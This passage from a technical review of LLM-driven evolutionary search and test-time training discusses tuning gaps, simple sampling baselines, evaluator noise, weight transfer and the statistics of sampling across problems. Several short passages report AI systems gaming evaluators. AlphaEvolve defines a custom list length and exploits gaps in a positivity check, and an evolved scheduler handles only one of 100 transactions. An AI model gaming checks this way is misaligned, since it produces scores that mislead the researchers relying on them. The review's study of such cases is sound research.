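which is 1 if the replay repeats the whole improvement, 0 if it only equals the parent, and negative if it does worse. The published figure does show that a saved prompt is enough to get a decent program of a different design. It leaves open how often a breakthrough would happen again.

### The tuning gap

Write a program as p = s(θ), where s is its structure and θ is the list of numbers in it that one can adjust, such as step sizes and penalty weights. Now keep the structure s₀ of some program fixed and tune only θ. Let f*_BO(s₀) be the best score that this reaches, and f*_evo the best score of the evolutionary run. The tuning gap is

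Δ(s₀) = f*_evo − f*_BO(s₀).

BO stands for Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses the results so far to choose which settings to try next.

Suppose that tuning the starting program of the toy run raises its score from 0.96 to 1.20. The run ended at 2.62, so the gap is 1.42. Tuning alone could have supplied 0.24 of the total gain of 1.66, and the rest required a different structure. Suppose also that tuning s₄, the best program after attempt 4, raises its score from 2.58 to 2.61. The gap is then 0.01, and tuning could have supplied three-quarters of the 0.04 that the run gained after that point. The two results are compatible because the early edits found a good structure and the last ones did little that an ordinary optimiser couldn't have done.

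Pelleriti and colleagues measured this on 36 programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems. A language model picked up to eight numbers in each program and a range for each, and the optimiser could then call the evaluator 24 times. Tuning improved 22 programs, made six worse and left eight unchanged. The researchers compared 15 of the tuned programs with the final best of the run they came from, and 13 matched or beat it. The largest gap was in a Heilbronn run that reached 0.521 in 100 iterations, while one of its intermediate programs reached 0.886 after tuning.

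These results apply to the later part of a run, since a program from the middle already contains the structure the run had found by then. The estimates could be off in either direction. With only 24 calls to adjust eight numbers, the optimiser may have missed better settings, which would make the true gap even smaller. But one of those numbers was how many times a program restarts its search, and the optimiser could raise it tenfold, so some of the "tuning" may have just let the program search for longer.

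A builder who wants to save lessons from a run should tune the parent before crediting the child's new idea with the gain. Otherwise the system may record that simulated annealing works well for packings, when the gain came from a better step size.

### How far plain sampling gets

The best of several runs is usually well above a typical run. If someone makes five independent runs and reports the best, that result has an even chance of being above the 87th percentile of single runs (because 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). A fair comparison therefore gives both methods the same number of runs.

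In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave two simple methods the same budgets as well-known evolutionary systems. Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt many times (2,000 on the mathematical problems) and keeps the best program. Sequential conditioned sampling (SCS) is the simple baseline from the ExpEvolve tests. On the mathematical problems, it works in batches of 20 programs, draws its three random examples from the previous batch's working programs, and starts afresh after ten batches. Neither method favours high-scoring programs when choosing what to show the model.

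| Domain | Budget | Independent sampling | SCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems | $20 each | Matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 4 | Matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 6 |
| Ten machine learning competitions | 24 hours each | Matched or beat AIDE on 2 | Matched or beat AIDE on 6 |
| Ten programming contest problems | 50 programs each | Beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 | Beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 |
| Scaffolds for answering mathematics questions | About 50 evaluated scaffolds | No clear difference from ShinkaEvolve | Not tested |

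Many of the margins were tiny. On the 26-circle problem, ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598, SCS 2.63590 and independent sampling 2.632. The largest difference was on the kissing number in 11 dimensions, where both simple methods found 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402. AlphaEvolve had found 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert advice. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem because of the cost, so its rank against SCS could easily be luck.

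These results are good evidence that a high final score doesn't require elaborate accumulation. Independent sampling can't accumulate anything, so whatever it finds comes from the model, the prompt and the evaluator. Memory may still help, though. SCS did better than independent sampling on the mathematical problems and in the competitions, and the main difference between the two is that SCS shows the model earlier programs.

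### Who chose the search space

All three methods in the mathematical tests often ended at about the same score. Gideoni and colleagues suspected that the way people had set up each problem limited how good the scores could get. They tested this on the uncertainty inequality, where the task is to find a function that makes a certain quantity as small as possible. The usual setup builds the function from a few standard polynomials, so a program only has to choose four coefficients. The best value before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all lowered it to 0.3521.

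The researchers then rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical trouble and allowed eight coefficients. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. Changing the setup gained about 0.0039, almost 20 times as much as searching within the old setup.

They also restricted the search space on three other problems. For example, when no circle could have a radius above 0.1, every method ended at 2.514. This is weaker evidence, because a restriction cannot raise the best possible score. The claim that the search space matters far more than the search algorithm therefore depends mainly on one improved formulation, although it also fits the frequent ties between methods.

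People made the important choice each time. Three mathematicians introduced the family with four coefficients, Google DeepMind adopted it for AlphaEvolve, and Gideoni and colleagues enlarged it. None of the search methods could have enlarged it, because the evaluator accepted only four coefficients.

The prompt also contained people's choices. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for the circles includes the best known result, a warning that a purely hexagonal arrangement may not be optimal, and recommendations for particular optimisation routines, including linear programming for the radii. ShinkaEvolve found its published packing in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with a minimal prompt. If the prompt made no difference, four successes in six runs would still be split this way one time in five. The usual prompt made both simple methods do worse than they did with no advice. Gideoni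 and colleagues speculate that its writers had watched ShinkaEvolve fail and added instructions against its particular mistakes. If so, the prompt contains lessons that people learned from earlier runs.

### Gains that exist only on the evaluator's tests

In the programming contests, a system receives its score on public tests, while the organisers rank entries on private ones. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 runs on the private tests, comparing each run's starting program with its final one. Nine had improved, nine had got worse, and 12 hadn't changed. Six of the nine losses were small, at 200 rating points or less. But on one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score and lost 1,610 points on the private tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

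Noise can have a similar effect even when the tests have no exploitable flaw. When ShinkaEvolve and similar methods search for scaffolds that answer mathematics competition questions, they usually score each scaffold by having it answer 30 questions three times. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that chance alone gives such a score a standard deviation of roughly 2 percentage points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would then appear about 5 points better than it is. In their tests, the scaffolds that automated methods had selected on the 2024 questions lost more than 10 points on the 2025 questions. A simple majority vote, which asks the model several times and takes the most common answer, lost about 5 points and scored higher than those scaffolds on the 2025 questions. ShinkaEvolve's evolved scaffold did carry over to other years, but these results make it less impressive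 as evidence of discovery. Testing the most promising fifth of the scaffolds more times before choosing one reduced the problem.

Sometimes the evaluator itself is wrong. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) describes a search for quantum error-correcting codes in which an exact check showed that a fast estimate had overrated how many errors the codes could handle. Which search method looked better also depended on the measure. On the amount of information the codes could hold, which the mistake didn't affect, a conventional genetic algorithm scored 1,037 after 14,000 evaluations, while the language model scored 704 after 213,000. But at two code sizes where the language model had failed, the genetic algorithm's codes were only about a third as good overall as the language model's best.

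### What people do around an AlphaEvolve run

People prepare the description, starting program and evaluator even for a system that trains its model during the run, such as the one in *ThetaEvolve* (2025).

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes eleven mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and started more than 2,300 experiments, or over 200 each on average. They rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. One participant, working on a question about matrices, did a series of short runs, changing the setup along the way, before letting any run for days.

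Many of the changes concerned the score. In one exchange, AlphaEvolve was making no progress on a mathematician's problem of slicing all the edges of a shape with as few planes as possible. A member of the AlphaEvolve team thought that counting planes gave the search too little direction, and the mathematician asked whether partial scores were possible. The natural choice was to reward slicing most of the edges, but the mathematician warned that slicing 99 percent of them is a very different problem from slicing all of them. The team member then suggested a large penalty for missed edges, which would let the search explore incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones. This compromise required understanding both the mathematics and how AlphaEvolve tends to behave.

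People also had to notice when a score rose without a real improvement. One user found that AlphaEvolve had created a new kind of list with its own definition of length. Georgiev and colleagues describe similar cases in their study of 67 mathematical problems. For example, when an evaluator checked that a function was positive only at certain points, AlphaEvolve could exploit the gaps between them.

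Georgiev and colleagues link the better results of expert users to the advice in their prompts. Insightful advice almost always improved the outcome significantly. Their clearest example concerns Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a q-by-q grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q of the q² points. The researchers then told it that one could leave out about q^(3/2) when q is a perfect square. It immediately found sets that left out a constant times that number, and eventually reached the full amount. For q = 101² = 10,201, ignoring constants, the number of points left out rises from about 94,000 to about 1,030,000.

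The hint specified what result to expect but not how to get it. It may have indicated that the system's current approach was far from the best, or it may have helped the model recall a published construction, since sets of this size were already known. In either case, the system had lacked an expectation about the result, and deciding what to expect is part of research judgment.

People made the other decisions too. They chose the problems, gave advice that often determined which ideas AlphaEvolve tried first, and decided when to stop. One mathematician watched a score approach the interesting region around −0.5 and concluded that it would probably never get there.

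They then applied what they had learned to the next problem. The AlphaEvolve team had noticed that the system did better on kissing numbers when they asked for a time-limited search that improved the points and the search method together. They wrote this and similar lessons into the prompt of an assistant that drafts new experiments, and they gave a second assistant a list of known ways to cheat an evaluator. Some users let their runs continue so they could extract an idea to use on other problems. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed a complicated construction, and the researchers simplified it by hand into one that beat the best known construction.

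When a group using AlphaEvolve succeeds on one problem after another, people probably carry much of the judgment from one problem to the next. How much is unclear, because neither study compares experts and beginners under controlled conditions. The preparation also isn't always long, averaging up to a few hours per problem according to Georgiev and colleagues. The assistants already apply some of the lessons without an expert present, although there is limited evidence that their advice improves results. A direct test would be to let a system write the whole setup for a new problem, with and without those stored lessons, and compare the results.

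Georgiev and colleagues report that results improved significantly when a single experiment covered a family of related problems, such as arrangements of different numbers of points in different dimensions. A search method that works for one case is often a good start for another. But the cases shared one evaluator and one program database, so the gain shows only that working on related problems together can help, not that finishing one problem helps with a later one. The researchers also found that programs generalised better when AlphaEvolve had access to earlier solutions only for small cases, which suggests that more stored experience isn't always better.

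### The store still matters

There is still evidence that the program database helps. In the FunSearch and AlphaEvolve ablations described earlier, results got clearly worse when the system always started from the same program. Several newer comparisons with equal budgets support the same conclusion.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares evolution with prompting alone for writing control programs for mobile networks. Each method got 64 proposals from the same model in each of ten runs. Prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals, while evolution kept improving. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) reports a larger difference for improvements to a solver's code. An agent working alone for 50 rounds gained 4.6 percent, whereas the same agent within an evolutionary search gained 13.2 percent. The lone agent also had some history to build on, since it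 refined its solution from round to round. The evolutionary search started in four different directions and pursued several at once, so some of its advantage may come from diversity.

Gains also depend on how a system uses the store. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) compares ordinary prompts, which show the best earlier programs with their scores, with prompts that hide the scores and prompts that show random earlier programs. Hiding the scores made little difference, and the paper concludes that choosing good programs to show is what helps. The model may therefore be copying patterns from good code more than working out why one program beat another. In *AdaEvolve* (2026), the system writes new suggestions for the model when progress stalls. Removing these suggestions hurt performance more than removing any other part tested, on both test problems, though the researchers ran each version only three times.

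The evidence from formal mathematics is more mixed. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) gave an evolutionary system 353 open Erdős problems, and it solved nine. A basic version, whose agents kept notes on their own attempts but shared nothing with each other, also solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the harder ones. This suggests that sharing mainly saves money. However, the researchers tried the basic version only on problems the full system had already solved, so it might have done worse on others.

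The largest study, *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026), gives the least support to elaborate stores of past programs. It compared 30 sets of search rules on three mathematical problems with four models, using more than 3.1 million model samples. The baseline always edits the best program so far. Choosing the program to edit from a larger group of top programs gave no significant gain for any combination of model and problem. Choosing it at random from the full history some of the time helped in a few combinations and hurt in others. The version that did this 20 percent of the time ranked highest overall, but its lead was no longer significant after correcting for the number of versions tested. The complete OpenEvolve design ranked lowest.

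Since even the baseline builds on its best program, the study tests only whether keeping and using more than one good program helps, not whether a store is useful at all. The effect varied with the model and the problem, which suggests that a fixed search procedure may not carry over well to new problems. Gupta and colleagues got better results by choosing the procedure during the run. They started 12 searches with different rules and kept the best five after a quarter of the run, the best two after half, and the best one after three-quarters. With the same compute as five complete baseline runs, this raised the average score from 84.35 to 85.75 percent. The method adapts to each problem using only early scores on that problem, so a system could benefit from it without having learned anything from earlier problems.

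## Checking what remains after a model is trained on a single problem

In the runs examined so far, the model did not change, so the system could keep what it learned only in its store. Some newer systems also train the model during the search. This seems closer to how a person learns from working on a problem, and it produces new weights that could be loaded for any other problem. Only tests on other problems can show whether those weights contain anything generally useful.

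### How TTT-Discover trains during a run

The method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, published in January 2026, is called TTT-Discover, short for Test-Time Training to Discover. Its algorithm is the common loop described earlier with one extra step. After adding an attempt to the store, the system also updates the weights:

θₜ₊₁ = train(θₜ, (d, sₜ, cₜ, aₜ, rₜ)).

The update uses the problem description d, the parent sₜ, the context cₜ, the model's output aₜ and the reward rₜ, which is zero if the new solution is invalid. The weights θ now have a subscript because each update changes the model that makes the next attempt. At the end the system still returns only its best solution, because the goal is to "solve this very problem rather than generalize to other problems".

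Each run has 50 training steps. In each step, the system makes 64 attempts from each of eight starting solutions, which gives 512 attempts per step and 25,600 per run. The model is gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published. Training does not change those weights, but adjusts a small set of extra ones called an adapter. A run costs about $500.

### Rewarding the best attempt instead of the average

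Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. That makes sense for a model that many people will use, but a discovery run needs only one excellent solution, and a model that usually fails is fine if it sets a record once. TTT-Discover therefore maximises an "entropic" objective. For attempts a from a starting solution s, it is

J = log E[exp(β R(s, a))],

where E is the average over the model's attempts and β controls how much the highest rewards count. Each attempt gets the weight

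w(a) = exp(β R(s, a)) / E[exp(β R(s, a))].

Training makes an attempt more likely if w − 1 is positive and less likely if it is negative. (A penalty also discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.)

Suppose the model makes four attempts to improve a circle packing. One crashes, two score 2.50, and one scores 2.60.

| Attempt | Reward | Standard: reward minus average | Entropic: w − 1, with β ≈ 19 |
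|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0 | −1.90 | −1.00 |
| First ordinary packing | 2.50 | +0.60 | −0.55 |
| Second ordinary packing | 2.50 | +0.60 | −0.55 |
| Best packing | 2.60 | +0.70 | +2.09 |

Standard training encourages the ordinary packings almost as much as the best one, mainly because they didn't crash. The entropic objective discourages them.

The result depends heavily on β. With β = 2, the two ordinary packings would get +0.24 each and the best one +0.51, so the model would again learn to produce all three. With a very large β, a few lucky attempts can dominate the update and make training unstable. TTT-Discover chooses β separately for each starting solution. It raises β until the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights and equal weights reaches ln 2, the same divergence as if it had ignored half the attempts and weighted the others equally. In the example, this gives β ≈ 19.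 The actual code also leaves each attempt out of its own average, which changes the numbers somewhat.

### Choosing where to start

The system picks starting solutions with a rule adapted from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program. It gives each stored solution the score

Q(s) + c × (R_max − R_min) × P(s) × √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the reward of the best child of s, or the reward of s if the system has never started from s. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the store. T is the total number of times the system has started from any solution, n(s) is the number of times it has started from s or a descendant of s, and c is a constant.

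Suppose packing A scores 2.55 and its best child scores 2.56, while packing B scores 2.50 but has one child that scores 2.62. Then Q is 2.56 for A and 2.62 for B, so this part of the rule favours B, even if most of B's other children crashed. AlphaZero would use the average outcome instead. The second part of the rule favours solutions the system has rarely tried. The scaffold also avoids using a solution and its descendants in the same batch.

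### What it found, and how much the training helped

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared TTT-Discover with 25,600 independent samples from the same model. In Erdős' minimum overlap problem, the goal is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that the most common difference between a member of one set and a member of the other occurs as rarely as possible. The denoising task is to remove measurement noise from data showing which genes individual cells use.

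| Problem | Best human result | Best of 25,600 samples | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 processor, microseconds | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder programming contest 39, points | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder programming contest 58, points | 847,674,723 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
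| Single-cell denoising, score on blood cells | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover didn't set a record on every problem. In a second kernel competition it was no faster than the best human entry, and on one of two inequalities it did worse than AlphaEvolve. Even independent sampling, which involves no learning, beat AlphaEvolve's result of 0.380924 on the Erdős problem.

TTT-Discover both trains the model and reuses earlier solutions, so comparing it with independent samples doesn't show how much each contributes. The researchers tested the two separately on the TriMul kernel. The table shows the best runtime in microseconds, measured with their own evaluator.

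| | No reuse of earlier solutions | Reuse |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Training | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training cut the runtime by 42 percent when the system could reuse earlier solutions and by less than 2 percent when it couldn't. Apparently the model has to start from a decent kernel to produce anything worth reinforcing. The training objective also mattered. When the system reused solutions but was trained on the average reward, as is standard, the best kernel took 1,986 microseconds, hardly better than with no training. These are single runs on one problem, but the differences are large.

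The training helps with the problem at hand, and some of the solutions also work beyond the conditions in which the system found them. The system timed its TriMul kernels only on H100 processors, yet its best kernel was also about twice as fast as the best human entry on the older A100. The denoising program, which it developed on pancreas data, beat existing methods on two other datasets. These results, like those for AlphaEvolve's kernels, show that the solutions generalise, but the trained model might be no better than the original at writing a different kernel.

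A model trained on a single problem may be of little use on others. Under the training objective, it can fail most of the time as long as it sometimes does very well on that one problem. The adapter may also have memorised parts of good solutions. However, the penalty for drifting probably preserves much of the model's general ability, and some of what helps with one kernel should help with others.

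### ThetaEvolve's transfer test

The main evidence that such training can transfer comes from *ThetaEvolve*, published in November 2025. This system adds reinforcement learning to a program database modelled on OpenEvolve's, but with room for 10,000 programs. At each step it picks 32 parents and has one model write 16 edits for each. The reward is the new program's score, rescaled on some tasks. Failures get small negative rewards, from −0.4 if the output contains no edit to −0.1 if the program runs but its solution breaks the rules. The system also penalises exact copies of programs already in the database, because a model in training may memorise its past successes.

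The transfer test used ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers first trained it separately on three problems, with three random seeds each. One was to pack 26 circles. Another, known as the third autocorrelation inequality, was to find a function whose overlap with shifted mirror images of itself has the lowest possible peak. The last was to find a 29-by-29 grid of +1s and −1s with the largest possible determinant.

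| Problem | Steps | Without training: average (best) | With training: average (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 200 | 2.03 (2.13) | 2.35 (2.52) |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 200 | 1.683 (1.616) | 1.641 (1.605) |
| Determinant (higher is better) | 100 | 0.33 (0.50) | 0.48 (0.56) |

The researchers then froze the weights from step 150 of the best circle-packing run and used that model in new searches. On circle packing, its solutions improved faster than the original model's, and its final best score was better. This alone doesn't show that the model had learned to search, because it could have been recalling good packing programs.

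The test on the other two problems rules out memorisation, since a memorised packing is useless there. The circle-trained model clearly beat the original on average, and often matched or beat models trained on those problems. Matching them on the determinant problem would mean an average of about 0.48 instead of 0.33. The best scores improved only slightly.

This is evidence that training on a single problem can teach a model something that helps on other problems, rather than only making it a specialist. But it doesn't show what the model learned. The most obvious candidate is how to write programs that run. Suppose the original model writes a valid program in 20 percent of its attempts and the trained one in 60 percent. In a batch of 512 attempts, the original would get about 102 chances to improve the score and the trained model about 307, so the trained model would do better on average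 even if its ideas were no better.

Learning the right output format was not enough to explain the benefit of training on the third autocorrelation inequality. The researchers tested this by training a control model with a reward of 1 whenever it produced a proper edit that changed the program, whatever the score. This model averaged 1.678, no better than the untrained model's 1.677 after a longer search, and its best score was worse.

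The control doesn't show what transferred. It trained and tested the model on the same problem, so it was not a transfer test. A transfer test would train a model for format alone on circle packing and then test it on the other problems. The control also gave the full reward to programs that crashed or broke the rules, so it never taught the model to write working code. A better control would reward every valid program equally. If that model did just as well on the other problems, the gain would be technical know-how.

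The evidence for transfer has other limits. The transferred weights came from one checkpoint of the most successful training run. The repeated searches show how much results vary between searches with that checkpoint, but not whether another training run would have produced a model that transfers equally well. All three problems require a Python program that searches for a mathematical object, and all use the same scaffold and edit format, so they are much more alike than circle packing and GPU kernels are. The small model also had a lot of room to improve, since even its best packing, at 2.52, was far below the 2.636 that stronger models reach. A model that already writes working code almost every time would have less to gain.

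### Training on one ordinary exercise

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, repeatedly trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single mathematics problem with a known answer. Its score on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6 to 35.7 percent, about as much as after training on 1,209 problems. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that one-example training is meant to improve a model on other problems, while TTT-Discover is meant to solve the problem it trains on.

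The result shows that training on a single problem can improve performance on many others, but the details suggest that the model learned little from the problem's content. One of the best training problems was an easy exercise about wind pressure on a sail. The model could already do every step except, sometimes, the last, and the official answer was slightly wrong (12.8 instead of 12.7). Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that the model already had the ability and that training mostly brought it out.

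Much of the gain came from formatting. When the researchers rewarded the model for any answer the grader could read, right or wrong, its average rose to 29.2 percent, compared with 35.0 percent when its answer to the sail problem had to match the official one. The format reward alone therefore produced two-thirds of the improvement. The rest probably came from better reasoning, because some scores kept rising after the format had stopped improving. For example, the benchmark average rose by 9.9 percentage points between steps 500 and 2,000, long after the model had mastered the training problem.

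In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on single mathematics problems and tested it in eight subject areas, including physics, chemistry and biology. After training on one prealgebra problem, the model's average score rose from 6.4 to 29.2 percent. Training on a selected set of over 1,000 problems gave 25.0 percent.

After training on a single prealgebra problem, the model's biology score rose from 5.1 to 51.7 percent. The original model probably knew many of the answers but failed to state them properly, since a prealgebra problem can't teach biology and just putting the same problem in the prompt, with no training, raised the score to 40.3 percent. The choice of problem also mattered. Training on a geometry problem improved the average over all subjects but caused negative transfer in mathematics, where the score fell from 20.4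 to 15.5 percent.

These experiments make ThetaEvolve's result more plausible but also show how easy it is to misread. A model can improve across many subjects because it has learned to finish its answers. Exercises with known answers also don't test judgment about which research problems or experiments are worth the effort.

### Whether the weights were needed

A system might store useful lessons from a run as text instead of training the model on them. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this within single problems. They switched off training in TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve and added two kinds of written notes. One kind holds practical advice about writing valid programs. The other describes ideas that raised a score, which the model adapts to each new parent program.

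The frozen model with notes beat the trained model on all five mathematical problems. On the Erdős problem with gpt-oss-120b, it reached 0.380862, compared with 0.380876 for the trained model and 0.380945 for the model with neither notes nor training. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, using notes took about 84 percent less computation than training, including the calls that wrote and used the notes.

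The margins are small, and Liu and colleagues took the scores with training from the original papers instead of repeating those runs. Their own ThetaEvolve runs used a single seed. Even so, the results weaken the case for training. With the 8-billion-parameter models, the frozen model did about as well as the trained one on two problems, even without notes. Combining notes with training did worse than notes alone on both problems where the researchers tried it. Training and notes each raised the share of valid programs, which fits the suspicion that such training partly teaches models to write working code.

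Liu and colleagues started each run afresh, so they did not test whether the notes or the weights help on another problem. Before reusing the notes, someone could remove whatever applies only to circles. The weights might still hold skills that are hard to put into words, and the one-example experiments offer some support for this. A 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 22.4 to 37.4 percent with the sail problem and a worked answer in the prompt, and to 40.2 percent with training on the problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 25.5 percent with the prompt and 35.0 percent with training, so the smaller model gained much more from training than from the prompt.

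Two other methods from October 2026 train only the part that makes higher-level choices. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to suggest changes of strategy, while a larger frozen model writes the code. *HarnessTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to propose search procedures for a frozen model to follow. The procedures it found also worked with stronger models on the same tasks, which doesn't show transfer between problems. These designs would still make it easier to test for judgment. If the small strategy model helped on a new problem, the gain couldn't come from that model having learned to code better, because the frozen model writes all the code.

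A model can also be trained on many problems before it is trained on a single one. In *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model that had learned from a large collection of optimisation tasks gained more from later training on a single problem.

### What to save and what to test

Anyone running a system like TTT-Discover should save the adapter at several points during the run, because the last version may be the most specialised. Adapters are small, so the extra copies take up little storage. Each one is useful only with the exact original model, so the record should include that model's version, the scaffold, the evaluator, the reward settings and the random seed. It should also include every attempt, including the failures and the model's reasoning. Without these records, no one could later write notes from the same experience and compare those notes with the adapter's weights.

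The tests should use a new problem and an empty program store. Otherwise, the trained model might do better only because it starts with better programs. Four comparisons distinguish between the main explanations.

| Compare the trained model with | If the two do equally well |
|---|---|
| The original model | The training left nothing useful for this problem |
| A model trained on the old problem to write any valid program | The gain is probably know-how about working code |
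| The original model with notes from the same run in its prompt | Text is enough, and people can check it |
| The original model, with both in a different scaffold | Any gain in the old scaffold depended on that scaffold |

The measured benefit of training can depend on the scaffold used in the comparison. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) tested adapters for agents that work on many tasks, not for single-problem discovery. With the original scaffold, an adapter for a 9-billion-parameter model raised the score on held-out tasks by 0.131. With an improved scaffold, the gain was only 0.007, within the noise. The study also trained a placebo adapter on the same records after shuffling the model's outputs between examples. The placebo made the model much worse than the original. This rules out the idea that any adapter would help, but the placebo was easy to beat because the shuffled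 outputs taught the model to give answers that didn't fit the task.

For each comparison, the builder should plot the best score against both the number of attempts and the number of valid candidates. If the trained model leads only when plotted against attempts, it writes working programs more often, but its programs are no better. The searches should also be as long as a real run. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models trained by reinforcement learning fall behind the original model as the number of attempts per problem grows, presumably because their attempts become less varied. In ThetaEvolve's transfer results, the average score rose clearly, but the best score, which is what a discovery system needs, rose only slightly. This would be consistent with the beginning of such a pattern.

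One checkpoint is not enough to support a general claim. Training three separate times on circle packing, and testing each resulting checkpoint on several new problems, would provide better evidence than running many searches with a single checkpoint. The new problems should include one similar to circle packing, such as placing 11 points in a triangle, and one very different, such as writing a GPU kernel. If the adapter helps with the first and hurts with the second, the builder can load it for geometry and leave it out for kernels, because the original weights haven't changed.

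## Counting problems rather than attempts

Suppose a discovery system makes 10,000 attempts to pack 26 circles, and trying symmetric arrangements first clearly pays off. That is good evidence about circles. To see how much it reveals about other problems, write the benefit of the habit in attempt j on problem i as

yᵢⱼ = μ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

The general effect μ is the average benefit over all the problems the system might face. The deviation bᵢ is how much more or less than average the habit helps on problem i, and eᵢⱼ is the luck of a single attempt. Let τ be the standard deviation of the bᵢ, which measures how much the benefit varies between problems, and let σ be the standard deviation of the eᵢⱼ. The benefit needs a scale that makes sense for every problem, because summed radii can't be averaged with running times.

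With n problems and m attempts on each, the simplest estimate of μ is the average of all nm results. If the deviations and the luck are independent, the variance of this estimate is

τ²/n + σ²/(nm).

More attempts on the same problems shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same formula for tests of language models, with questions in place of problems and repeated answers in place of attempts. In its example, answering every question twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

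The table shows the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, for two invented cases with σ = 2.

| Spread between problems | 10,000 attempts on one problem | 4 attempts on each of 25 problems |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | √(1 + 4/10,000) ≈ 1.0 | √(1/25 + 4/100) ≈ 0.28 |
| τ = 0.1 | √(0.01 + 4/10,000) ≈ 0.10 | √(0.01/25 + 4/100) ≈ 0.20 |

When problems differ a lot, 100 attempts on 25 problems give a much better estimate of the general effect than 10,000 attempts on one, but the single-problem design is better when problems are very similar. With these numbers, the two designs are equally good at τ ≈ 0.2.

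The long run has the smaller error in the second row only because it has 100 times as many attempts. With 100 attempts on one problem, the error would be 0.22, slightly worse than 0.20. For a fixed total number of attempts, spreading them over more problems never makes the estimate worse, but each new problem needs a description and an evaluator. If writing these takes the same resources as c attempts, the best number of attempts per problem is (σ/τ)√c. For c = 100, this gives 20 attempts when τ = 1 and 200 when τ = 0.1.

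The formula also understates the error of long runs, because attempts that build on each other are not independent. If the luck of any two attempts in the run had a correlation of just 0.01, 10,000 attempts would be equivalent to about 99 independent ones. The long run's error in the second row would then be 0.22, and the long run would no longer be the better option.

### How much problems differ

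A researcher cannot tell from a single run that its evidence is narrow. Someone who looked only at the scores from the circle run would calculate a standard error of 2/√10,000 = 0.02, even if the true error were 1.0. The scores depend on μ and b₁ only through their sum, so they contain no information about τ.

With several problems, one can estimate τ. The problem averages should have a variance of τ² + σ²/m, so subtracting σ²/m, the part due to luck, leaves τ². In the first row of the table, the 25 averages would have a variance of about 2, of which 1 is due to luck. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies the same split to tests of AI agents and points out that more tasks improve the estimate of the variance between tasks, while more trials per task improve the estimate of the variance due to luck.

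The comparison should use the same problem for runs with and without the habit. Otherwise, differences in difficulty between problems will look like differences in the habit's value. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) handles a similar issue when comparing versions of an agent, by subtracting each task's average score before pooling the results.

The value of a search habit might differ between problems. One example is the choice between many short runs and a few long ones, which Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) studied in *Evolution or Illusion?*. They ran each of three evolutionary systems 40 times on every task, for 200 iterations per run, and used the logs to calculate which split of the budget would have given the best expected score. The table shows the best split for a tenth of the full budget, as runs × iterations.

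| System | Scheduling language model requests | Planning data transfers | Scheduling transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4 × 196 | 6 × 134 | 4 × 198 |
| OpenEvolve | 36 × 22 | 5 × 162 | 13 × 60 |
| AdaEvolve | 7 × 115 | 7 × 114 | 19 × 40 |

With EvoX, the first task favours a few long runs, and that lesson would have suited the other two tasks. With OpenEvolve, the first task favours many short runs, but the second favours a few long ones. How well a lesson transfers can therefore depend on the system as well as on the problems.

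These differences may matter less than they seem. On the first task, OpenEvolve's expected score was 26.240 with one full-length run and 26.256 with 40, so choosing the wrong split would have made almost no difference. The transaction results are also doubtful, because the evaluator never checked that a program had scheduled every transaction, and AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one out of 100. A builder estimating τ needs to know how much the score changes with the habit, not only which setting scored best.

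Some advice seems to help on almost every task. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents on 87 tasks, with and without written instructions. The instructions helped in most combinations of task and model and hurt in a few. Each combination had only three trials, so some of the harm may have been due to chance.

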